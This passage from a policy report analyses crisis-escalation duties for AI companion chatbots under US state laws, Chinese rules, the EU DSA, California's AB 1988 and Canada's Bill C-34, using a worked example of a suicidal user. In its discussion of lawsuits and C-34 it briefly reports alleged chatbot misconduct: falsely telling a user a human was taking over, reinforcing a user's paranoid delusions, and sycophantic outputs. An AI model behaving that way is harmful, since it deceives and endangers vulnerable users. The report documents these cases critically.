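The outcomes that matter most happen outside the app, where they are hard to track. Crisis lines promise confidentiality, and some don't know who is calling. Van der Burgt and colleagues could count the people who followed the link to the Dutch helpline, but they couldn't find out who contacted it later because it is anonymous. Koko collected no names, ages or locations.

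An operator could still count how many people reached the crisis line, without identifying any of them. When Dana taps the link, the system could create a random code. The crisis line would return the code marked "answered" or "not answered", and both sides would then delete it. The operator should publish only totals, and combine small groups so that nobody can recognise one person in a small town.

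To learn whether Dana was safe a week later, somebody has to ask her. The operator should wait until the crisis has passed and make clear that refusing won't affect her access to help. The people who answer will not be typical. In the Koko trial, only 41% of flagged users answered, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk. Hanson notes a similar problem with laws that let people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, because those who withdraw may be the ones researchers most need to understand. Respecting people's choice not to take part leaves gaps in the results, so operators should report how many people are missing.

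### Whether escalation by AI reduces harm

No published study shows that escalation started by an AI system reduces suicide, self-harm or violence. The best studies measure earlier steps, such as how quickly a human responds or whether the user seeks help.

The Koko trial comes closest to a direct test. The software showed a list of crisis services to everyone it flagged. Half of these users, chosen at random, got a version that also asked how likely they were to use the services. If they were unlikely to, it asked what was stopping them and tried to correct misconceptions, such as the belief that calling a crisis line usually brings the police. Users of that version were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. But the result comes only from users who answered the survey, one of the researchers had co-founded Koko, and the trial did not measure harm. Because both groups received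 referrals, the trial also can't show whether a referral is better than nothing.

The Dutch trial adapted the idea and got a less encouraging result. Its participants had taken a self-test on the helpline's website and had not been flagged by an AI. Of those who received a message tailored to their reason for not calling, 33.1% followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received general advice. This difference could easily be due to chance. The tailored group did say they were more likely to make contact later, so the message would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only intentions.

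Swaminathan and colleagues showed that software can bring a crisis to a specialist's attention in minutes, but left measuring the effect on patients' health to future work. The telehealth company had a crisis team and each patient's records, which a general chatbot operator lacks.

Reaching a counsellor can lead to further help. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* cites a US study of crisis lines in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral later used mental health care. Those callers had called on their own initiative, so people whom a chatbot persuades to call may behave differently.

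A trial that measured harm would have to be large. If 1% of flagged users attempt suicide within a month and a warm handoff reduces this to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest operators have enough users, but they would also need to know what happened to those users afterward. Withholding crisis resources from anyone for a comparison would be wrong, but an operator could give everyone a link to those resources and randomly offer some users a warm handoff as well, or introduce the handoff in different regions at different times. Independent researchers should run the trial, with a rule for stopping early if one group is suffering more harm.

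## What laws in force require

Several US states and China already require parts of an escalation pathway. The US laws usually require a protocol for responding to suicidal statements and a referral to a crisis service. New York, California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut follow this pattern, and none requires a human to read the conversation or talk with the user. A second California law requires more for children.

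Only two of the five laws are in force as of December 2026. New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. The duties in Washington, Oregon and Connecticut start on 1 January 2027.

### A protocol and a referral

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is typical. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

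| Law | What triggers the duty | What must follow | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | A referral | Not required |
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | A referral | Not required |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | A referral | Optional |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | A referral with a link to 988, then "additional intervention" if the user continues | Not required |
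| Connecticut, SB 5 | A risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | A referral to mental health evaluation and treatment | Not required |

The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires "automated or human-mediated responses" that refer users to crisis resources. The operator can choose either kind, so a banner with the referral is enough.

These laws regulate the operator's procedure much more than its results. New York's text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal statements. None of the laws sets a maximum time for a person to respond or requires the operator to check that anyone answers. The operator in the earlier worked example could comply even though only 26% of users in imminent danger reached a counsellor, because its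 screen showed most of them a working link.

California's wording could also lead a cautious operator to make its chatbot worse. The law requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", without limiting this to harmful content. Read strictly, that might cover a chatbot asking Dana whether she is thinking about killing herself, which is good practice. The wording in Oregon and Washington is safer because Oregon's law targets content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and Washington's targets content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it.

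Accounts of Connecticut's wording differ. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes "reasonable efforts" to detect any expression that indicates a risk, and DLA Piper (2026) uses the same phrase. But a nonpartisan bill summary, quoted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), refers to "evidence-based methods" for detecting expressions "clearly showing" a risk, and Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) also describes the protocols as evidence-based. The difference matters for Dana's first message, which indicates a risk but may not clearly show one. An operator can avoid the problem by using a tested detector and responding both to statements that indicate a risk and to those that clearly show one.

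Other states have passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found in June that every companion chatbot law enacted by then required a protocol and a referral. The table lists the states not covered above, with bill numbers from Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

| State | Law | How it differs from the usual duty |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | HB 1263 | Applies to any publicly available conversational AI service, and requires age estimation |
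| Georgia | SB 540 | Includes self-harm related to eating disorders |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | Covers chatbots that do not sustain a relationship |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Covers chatbots that do not sustain a relationship |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | No wider trigger |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | Includes harm to others |

Governors have signed all of these laws, but start dates vary, so some may not yet apply. Hawaii's governor signed a companion chatbot law, SB 3001, after MultiState's count. Maine's LD 1727 requires only a notice that the chatbot is not human. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

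### Which chatbots the laws cover

California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations, even if the company does not market it as a companion. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names ChatGPT and Gemini as possible examples. Washington's definition is similar.

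New York and Oregon define companions more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The operator of a general assistant could therefore argue that New York's law doesn't cover the assistant, especially if it never asks about emotions unprompted.

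The California Broadband & Video Association opposed AB 1988, the California pause bill, because it used California's existing definition, and asked for New York's narrower one instead. A narrower definition would be reasonable for a law that made operators pay for human review of every flag. But if a law requires only a referral, covering a few extra products adds little burden, and leaving out general assistants could exclude a large share of the people who need help.

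Dana lives in Ohio, which is not on Gluck and Fryc's list of states with chatbot laws, so whether she gets a referral depends on company policy. An operator may well use the same protocol nationwide, since that is simpler than running different versions for different states, but Ohio has no chatbot law to stop it from dropping the protocol later.

### Where a law requires more than a referral

Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot will provide additional intervention for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This addresses the pattern of repeated referrals in the Raine case. However, the law assigns the intervention to the AI companion, so a human doesn't have to provide it. Showing Dana the same number a third time probably would not qualify, but asking whether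 she is safe, helping her make a safety plan or offering a warm handoff might.

California's addition is more specific but protects only children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that allow children to give a clear referral within the service. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of the following:

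- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent helpline

Because the operator can choose, a one-tap link would satisfy the law. ChatGPT already has one, so this part of Adam's Law may not change much for its younger users. An operator that relies on the link doesn't have to tell a parent about the danger before a child is harmed. It must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It is strange that a law about preventing deaths imposes its firmest duty to notify only after such harm has occurred.

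The parental route has better safeguards. The operator must not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is notifying the parent. Children with linked accounts must also know in advance that this can happen. Software would struggle to judge whether a parent is dangerous, so an operator that chooses this route will probably need a human reviewer, even though the law doesn't require one.

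The word "determines" could create a loophole, because the law does not specify whether a high classifier score counts as a determination or whether a person has to confirm it. An operator without human reviewers might argue that it never determined that anyone was in danger. Regulators could close the loophole by treating any score above the operator's own threshold for imminent danger as a determination.

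Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections, including the direct crisis connection, to adults as well. An operator that excludes children must check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from nearly all the other requirements. Adults-only services such as Claude may therefore have few new duties, although SB 243's referral rule will still apply to them.

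Two less prominent provisions could improve the pathway more than the choice between alerting a parent and showing a link. By 2028, operators must test their interfaces with samples of children and parents to check whether both groups can find and use the safety features, and they must repeat the tests every two years. These tests would show whether a 13-year-old notices the crisis button. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Many companion apps are small, so the exemption may cover some of the products that most need an audit.

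Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's rules for users the operator knows are minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion takes effect in January 2027 and most of the replacements take effect in July, which appears to leave a six-month gap. SB 243's crisis protocol remains in force throughout for users of all ages.

California's AB 2023 was the Assembly companion to SB 1119, the version the governor signed. SB 300 would have tightened the rules on sexual material for minors, but its January 2026 text did not change the crisis protocol. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that the bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August. The bill died when the legislative session ended.

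Connecticut and Rhode Island also go beyond the usual duty by covering danger to other people. But Connecticut only requires the operator to refer the user to mental health care. If Dana had threatened her former manager, the operator would not have to warn the manager or call the police. Neither New York's nor California's law would have required OpenAI to report an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's.

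### What "evidence-based" and "clinical best practices" mean

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. The phrase is in the part on annual reports, yet those reports count referrals and contain no measurement of ideation. A committee analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243*, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular outside audits. The measurement rule may fit that version better than the one that passed. Oregon's wording is clearer because it applies "evidence-based methods" directly to detection.

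Operators can't easily tell what evidence would be enough. They could use an established clinical instrument such as the Columbia scale, but the evidence for that scale comes from people answering questions about suicide, not from software reading conversations about other subjects, such as job applications. A chatbot would have to ask those questions to use the scale as intended.

An operator could instead test its own detector against clinicians' judgements, but it would still be unclear how accurate the detector must be, and on whose messages. The choice of messages can greatly change a detector's score, as it did in the telehealth study, so an operator could choose messages on which its detector scores well. And if "evidence-based" meant proven to predict who will attempt suicide, Hanson's account of existing methods suggests that no operator could comply.

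"Clinical best practices" is easier to interpret. Clinicians broadly agree on asking directly about suicide, planning for safety and involving other people. But Oregon's law applies these practices to software, which cannot see the patient or arrange the next appointment as a clinician can. Clinicians also disagree about particular cases, as the K-Bench ratings of suicide risk showed.

Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* argues for clear, objective requirements on concrete product features, and a narrow defence for operators that can show they complied in good faith. Clear rules would help small companies that can't afford to guess what a court will decide. But a law that prescribed one technique would soon go out of date. If lawmakers wrote today's keyword lists into a statute, operators might keep using them long after better detectors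 were available.

A law would do better to specify how crisis detectors are tested than how they work. It could require each operator to test its detector on a sample of its users' conversations, with independent clinicians as judges, and to publish the share of crises missed and the share of flags that were wrong. Regulators could update the details. Colorado's attorney general released draft regulations in August 2026 that indicate which age estimation techniques would meet the state's chatbot law, according to Eichen and Leong. A regulator could do the same for crisis detection.

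Until then, an operator's best protection is probably a written record of how it chose its threshold, who checked the results and what it changed afterwards. The record would also help if a court or regulator applied the looser standard of reasonable efforts.

### How detection duties meet health-data privacy laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects mental health information that software infers from other data, such as a classifier's prediction that a user is suicidal. A company generally needs the person's consent to collect this information unless it needs the information to provide a service the person requested. It generally needs separate consent to share the information.

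From January 2027, operators in Washington will have to look for suicidal statements under one law and protect the results under another. HB 2225 doesn't explain how the two laws interact. Basic detection should be defensible, because an operator can't lawfully offer a companion chatbot without it and can argue that it needs the data to provide the service. Other state laws leave less room for conflict. Connecticut's general privacy law, for example, has exceptions for complying with other laws and for urgent steps to protect someone's life.

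The steps after detection are harder to justify without consent. Sending a summary to a crisis line or alerting Dana's sister shares her information with others. If the operator keeps her conversation so that clinicians can label it and engineers can improve the detector, it is using the conversation for something she did not request. Yet operators can't show that their methods are evidence-based without studying real conversations, so an operator that takes the evidence standard more seriously will want to keep more sensitive data.

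An operator can reduce this conflict by separating the two uses. It can detect a crisis, respond and delete the score after a short period, and ask some users for permission to include their conversations in research. It should ask at a calm moment, because agreement during a crisis means little.

Adam's Law deals with the problem more directly for children. It restricts what operators can do with a child's personal information but allows uses necessary to protect user safety or comply with the law. It also requires long-term memory to be off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. That exception probably permits notes like OpenAI's safety summaries.

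The same law requires operators to keep some data after they notify a parent of an imminent threat or learn of a death or serious self-harm. For at least three years, they must preserve conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, and they can't delete the child's account. This would help families like the Shamblins and the Raines, who had to search for their sons' conversations. But some families might want the data deleted, and a teenager who recovers may not want a company to keep a record of the crisis until they are an adult.

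### What operators have to report

California's reports begin on 1 July 2027. Each year, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year
- what protocols they have for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- what protocols they have to prohibit the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions

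The reports must not identify users, and the office must post data from them online. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be keeping the counts they will have to report.

Washington and Oregon require operators to report publicly rather than to a state agency. Operators in Washington must publish the previous year's number of referrals, along with their protocols, on their websites and in their apps. Those in Oregon must post a report online by 31 December each year. Oregon lawmakers replaced a requirement to report to the state's health authority with public posting before the bill passed, although the Lines for Life press release says the data go to the authority. Because each Oregon report covers the year before, the figures for 2027, the law's first year, might not appear until the end of 2028. New York's law requires no report.

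Referral counts can also mislead when people compare operators. In the earlier example, the detectors with 99% and 99.9% specificity found equally many people in crisis, but the first would produce nearly five times as many referrals if every flag triggered one. A reader might think that the operator using it had more users in crisis or did more to help them. The laws also require operators to count notices rather than people. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100.

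The reports would be much more useful if they included the number of users, the number of people who received a referral and the number who used the link. Operators could add these voluntarily, since California's ban on extra information applies only to the report to the state.

The descriptions of protocols may be more valuable than the counts. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that Oregon's disclosures must cover how clinical best practices inform the chatbot's response when a user remains suicidal after a referral. Researchers could compare these descriptions, test whether products follow them, and point out operators whose chatbots only offer another hotline number.

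### Who enforces the laws

California's SB 243 relies on lawsuits by people who suffer an injury because of a violation. They can seek a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon's law is nearly the same. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general and private individuals can both enforce the law, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains.

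Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue.

How a law calculates penalties affects which failures are expensive. Suppose a faulty update removes the crisis link for 30 days and affects 2,000 children. Under New York's daily penalty, the maximum would be $450,000 regardless of how many people were affected. Under Adam's Law, which sets penalties per child, the maximum for negligence would be $10 million. A per-child penalty gives large operators a stronger reason to check every update, while a daily penalty gives operators of any size a reason to fix the problem quickly.

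In a private lawsuit, a family would have to show both that the operator had no adequate protocol and that this caused the injury. The operator could reply that many people ignore referrals, so another one would have changed nothing. That argument would be weaker under Oregon's law, which requires operators to plan for users who ignore referrals. Regulators can more easily act before anyone is hurt, because they can test a product without having to find a victim.

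The deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin came before the New York and California laws took effect, so their families' lawsuits are unlikely to settle how courts will interpret those laws. Separately from those laws, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in December 2025, warning that sycophantic and delusional outputs could be "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. The letter concerns how chatbots talk to users and is not an enforcement action.

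### China's duty to contact someone

Unlike the five US laws, Chinese law requires a provider that detects a life-threatening situation, such as a user's intention to commit suicide, to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The rule comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which five Chinese government bodies published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) discusses the December 2025 draft, which targeted addiction and other psychological harms and required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) does not mention this requirement in its summary of the final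 measures. Going by that summary, software could continue the conversation while the provider reaches the contact.

The final rules still require providers to employ content management staff, in proportion to the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. Providers must also have an emergency response plan. When a user shows extreme emotions but isn't in mortal danger, the rules require a milder response, in which the chatbot produces calming content and encourages the user to seek help.

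Service agreements in China must require users to provide their age and details of a guardian or emergency contact, so a provider should already have someone to call. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, by contrast, helps only users who set it up. But a required contact may not be someone the user trusts. Adam's Law has an exception for abusive guardians, while Latham & Watkins describe none in China's rules. False alarms would also frighten many families unless a human reviewed each case first.

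The measures apply to services that simulate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they might not cover a Chinese user who, like Dana, was writing job applications. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies users in extreme situations and responds to emergencies.

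The fines are small. If a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, authorities can impose a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or roughly $15,000 to $30,000. The upper figure equals two days of New York's maximum daily penalty. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much more serious threat to a large company.

### A European duty to report threats

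Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act could require a report to the police. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities under this article if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely crimes as well as those that have already taken place, and the text does not require the danger to be imminent.

It is unclear whether a chatbot that stores users' conversations counts as a hosting service. If it does, an operator whose reviewers read a credible plan for a shooting would have to report it, even if the attack seemed months away. The duty would not normally apply to Dana's second message, because she threatens only herself and suicide is generally not a crime in EU countries.

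## Bills that would require a live human, a pause or disclosure of police reporting

Two bills in 2026 went further than the referral laws. California's AB 1988 would have stopped the chatbot from replying until someone working for the operator had read the conversation. Canada's Bill C-34 would require the chatbot to send the user to a service where a person is available. AB 1988 died in the California Senate in the summer, and a House of Commons committee was still holding hearings on C-34 on 1 December.

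### AB 1988: from a 20-minute pause to a human reviewer

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, in February 2026. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Los Angeles organisation that answers 988 calls, promoted the bill as its outside sponsor.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) reprints the original February wording alongside the April amendments. Under the February version, when a user first expressed a crisis, the chatbot had to acknowledge their distress, encourage them to seek human support, give the 988 details and mention that a pause might follow. If the user then repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot had to stop for 20 minutes, but no person had to review the conversation.

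The April version replaced the timer with a person and moved the duties from the chatbot to the operator:

- The operator publishes a policy on how it identifies and responds to credible crisis expressions, which are statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.
- After one such statement, the chatbot immediately warns the user that another within 72 hours will suspend the conversation until a human has reviewed it. The warning also shows the 988 contact options.
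- After another statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying. The user sees a message that explains the pause and shows the 988 options again.
- A human moderator reads the statements in context, decides what to do under the operator's policy and records the reasons. The operator can't end the pause before then.
- From 2028, the operator reports each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the statements it detected, the length of each pause and the action it took.

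The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains that the bill required a human moderator "to take a hard look at the flagged conversation" but did not dictate the outcome. An operator could have complied by ending every pause after a brief review. The Board of Behavioral Sciences read the notification clause as requiring every policy to cover alerting contacts or authorities, whereas the committee listed this as something a policy may include.

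The February version forbade the chatbot to "diagnose, label, or assess risk levels of a user", a bad rule because it could have stopped the chatbot from asking Dana whether she had a plan. The amended April version only barred the operator from giving her a diagnosis or a risk assessment during the pause.

But the new warning could have discouraged Dana from being honest, because it would have told her that one more statement like her last would cut off the conversation. If she wanted company more than help, she would have had a reason to hide how she felt or open another app. The operator should tell users about a pause in advance, but the warning would be less threatening if the next step were a conversation with a counsellor rather than silence.

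The 72-hour window also meant that someone who wrote every fourth day that they intended to die would have received a warning each time but never a pause.

The annual reports would have partly made up for the lack of a deadline for review. They would have covered the length of each pause, so the state could have spotted an operator that left people waiting overnight, though only after the end of the year. SB 243's referral counts can't show such delays.

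Pauses would also have needed staff. In the earlier worked example, the detector flagged 11,335 of every million users in a week. If a quarter of them set off another flag within 72 hours, about 2,830 people would have their conversations paused. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 470 hours a week and require 16 reviewers per million users. That is a quarter of the staff needed to read every flagged conversation, but the work is more urgent because each user is waiting.

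### How AB 1988 died

AB 1988 had little visible opposition in the Assembly. The floor analysis, *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (California Assembly, 2026), lists committee votes of 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0 and one opponent, the California Broadband & Video Association, which wanted a narrower definition of companion chatbot. The Assembly passed the bill, and it reached the Senate on 21 May.

AB 1988 never got a hearing in the Senate privacy committee. GovBuddy's history of the bill lists three, on 12, 22 and 26 June, all cancelled at Pellerin's request. The committee's *Agenda* for 22 June still listed the bill as its fifth item (California Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, 2026). That day the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, announced that it would testify and that it opposed the bill unless the author amended it (CCIA,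 2026). Helms (2026) confirmed in July, in *Legislative Update*, that the bill had died in the committee.

The official record gives no reason for the cancellations. Industry pressure may explain them, but the first came ten days before CCIA's announcement. Pellerin may also have lacked the votes or decided other chatbot bills had a better chance. Adam's Law, which covers children, passed that summer. The Assembly privacy committee had already suggested integrating AB 1988 with existing law.

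The two-year legislative session has ended, so AB 1988 can't be revived. A mandatory pause in California would require a new bill.

### Canada's Bill C-34: a human who is available now

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 attracted the most attention, but the bill also includes separate duties for chatbots. The government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* gives the general rationale that digital services should be responsible for the risks because they design the systems.

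Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) counts a system as a chatbot service only if it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which may resemble friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. This definition probably includes general assistants, as California's does, but regulations will determine which chatbot services have to comply.

Section 51 contains the crisis duty. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), it applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone else. The service must immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to a crisis service, which must connect the user with an immediately available human.

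The requirement for an available human makes section 51 stronger than the US referral laws. An operator in Washington or New York can comply by showing a number that nobody answers. Under C-34, the operator would need to know whether someone is likely to answer. But section 51 doesn't require a warm handoff. The chatbot would only have to direct Dana to the service, so she might still have to call it herself.

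The meaning of "interrupt" is also unclear. A message that Dana can dismiss in a second might count, or the chatbot might have to stop for the rest of the evening. Section 52 allows regulations on emergency measures, and these could settle the question.

The duty could send many people to crisis lines. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users in Canada and uses the detector from the worked example. It would interrupt about 113,000 people a week, of whom 13,500 would be in crisis. If 35% of those in crisis followed the link, as in the earlier example, crisis lines would receive about 4,700 contacts. If 5% of the people interrupted by mistake also followed it, they would add about 5,000. C-34 would let the government charge operators for the cost of the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, but that charge would not pay for counsellors.

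C-34 would also require chatbot operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human in circumstances likely to mislead the user. This might cover messages like those in which ChatGPT allegedly told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over. Operators would also have to make a "resource person" available to users, but this duty is separate from providing access to a crisis counsellor.

### A duty to publish police criteria, not to call the police

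DLA Piper thinks the crisis duty is almost certainly a response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. However, section 51 does not require operators to tell the police about a dangerous user, and section 58 requires only disclosure of police reporting.

Under section 58, each operator must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish it. The plan must disclose "the criteria and processes, if any," that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another police force about content suggesting a risk of death or serious bodily harm (quoted in Geist, 2026). It must also state how many notifications the operator made and in what circumstances.

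The words "if any" mean that an operator doesn't need to have criteria. It could satisfy section 58 by publishing a plan stating that it never contacts the police. An operator with criteria could set them as high as it liked. Such a plan might be embarrassing after an attack, but the failure to report would not itself breach this section.

If the disclosure duty had been in force in June 2025, Canadians could have learned that OpenAI reported only credible and imminent risks. Police and researchers could have challenged that threshold before the attack. Disclosure might have led OpenAI to change the policy, but the police could not have learned about Jesse Van Rootselaar from it.

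The notification figures would also be useful. Every plan under C-34 would have to include them, whereas OpenAI chose when to announce its count of police referrals. Ideally, the "circumstances" reported would include what the police found.

Publishing the criteria for police reports could help someone planning violence avoid being reported. The public needs to know the general standard, such as a serious threat against an identifiable person, but an operator can limit the risk by keeping its detection rules private, including which phrases trigger a flag.

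C-34 leaves open whether operators should have a duty to report to the police. Geist says a later review must advise on this. He calls it a five-year review, while DLA Piper says the first review must take place within three years of the Act coming into force, and later ones every five years.

The review is a long way off. The House of Commons Heritage committee heard from the responsible minister, Marc Miller, on 1 December 2026. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the same committee that there was "much to support" in the bill. But he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that doesn't yet exist. Even if Parliament passes C-34 quickly, DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force.

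### One conversation under both bills

Suppose Dana lives in California for the AB 1988 columns below and in Canada for the C-34 column, and both bills apply to her chatbot. She sends her first message at 9:00 p.m. and her second at 9:20. At 9:30 she writes that she means it.

| Time and message | AB 1988, February version | AB 1988, April version | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, she would not mind not waking up | Probably nothing, because she states no clear intent or desire to harm herself | Probably nothing | An interruption and a route to an available human, if passive thoughts count as suicidal ideation |
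| 9:20, she will end her life tonight | A supportive reply, 988 and notice that a pause may follow | 988 and a warning that another such statement will bring a pause | An interruption and a route to an available human |
| 9:30, she means it | A 20-minute pause | A pause until a moderator has reviewed the case | The same duty again |
| 9:50, no further message | The chatbot may resume | The pause continues if nobody has finished the review | Depends on the regulations |

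C-34 works best for the 9:20 message, because it gets Dana to a person without waiting for her to repeat herself. It may be too strong at 9:00, when a question would be better than an interruption. AB 1988 would probably require nothing in response to the 9:00 hint, and at 9:20 it would require a referral that SB 243 already requires.

The April version of AB 1988 is the only one that guarantees someone working for the operator reads Dana's messages. That person could notice that she has stopped replying and might alert her sister if the operator's policy allowed it. Under C-34, the chatbot could direct Dana to a counsellor without anyone at the company knowing she was in danger. If she didn't call, section 51 would not require anyone to follow up.

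If Dana instead threatened at 9:20 to kill her former manager, both bills would apply much as they would to a threat against herself. Under AB 1988, she would see a warning and the 988 number, and a moderator might call the police after another statement. Under C-34, the operator would interrupt the conversation, direct her to a human and follow whatever criteria it had published for reporting to police. Neither bill would require anyone to warn the manager.

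A single law could combine the better parts of both by requiring an offer of a live responder after the first clear statement of intent, and then human review by a deadline.

### Whether the state should order a pause

Pellerin argued that "every minute matters" when someone signals that they may harm themselves or others. Didi Hirsch added that timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk, often within minutes. This is a strong argument for connecting people to a counsellor quickly, but AB 1988 guaranteed only a review by an employee or agent of the operator, with no time limit. Its supporters could reply that a silent chatbot would make Dana more likely to press the 988 link, which is plausible but untested.

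Didi Hirsch's support letter cited a lawsuit, apparently the Raine case, and described it as alleging that the chatbot failed to direct a 16-year-old boy to human support. If OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is right, the case gives the sponsor a better argument for its bill, because a rule requiring only referrals would have changed little. The April version of AB 1988 could have required someone to read the conversation.

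The Assembly privacy committee lists 18 cases in which people have alleged that a chatbot contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. One concerns a 26-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT in August 2025 that his preparations for suicide were complete. According to the committee, the conversation was not escalated to the authorities. His statement would very likely have counted under AB 1988, but the bill would have required a pause only if he made another such statement within 72 hours.

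But a rule based on stated intent would miss some cases on the list. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. A user with such delusions may never tell the chatbot that he intends to hurt anyone. Preventing such deaths depends more on how the chatbot responds to delusions than on a pause.

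CCIA objected that AB 1988 prescribed both the procedure and the content of the messages, and wanted the law to focus on safety outcomes. It has a point about the messages. The bill would have required operators to tell every user in crisis that many people feel relief after a short talk with a counsellor, even if researchers later found wording that worked better.

Nobody can enforce an outcome rule without measuring the outcome, and operators don't publish how many users in crisis they miss or how many reach a counsellor. If the industry wants outcome rules, it should accept independent tests and publish the results. Until then, regulators can at least check whether operators follow a required procedure.

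CCIA also complained that the bill's standards were too vague. This is consistent with calling the bill too prescriptive, because it was prescriptive about messages but left "credible" open to interpretation, so a novelist's dialogue or a bitter joke could have triggered a pause. Requiring contextual analysis would have reduced such errors but not eliminated them.

Industry and civil-liberties critics both object on privacy grounds. CCIA warned that human review and reporting could expose users who discuss sensitive topics. In Canada, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that section 51 will shape what users can realistically discuss, even though it doesn't ban any topic. People may stop talking about dark thoughts if they expect the chatbot to cut them off, and operators may interrupt too often to avoid penalties.

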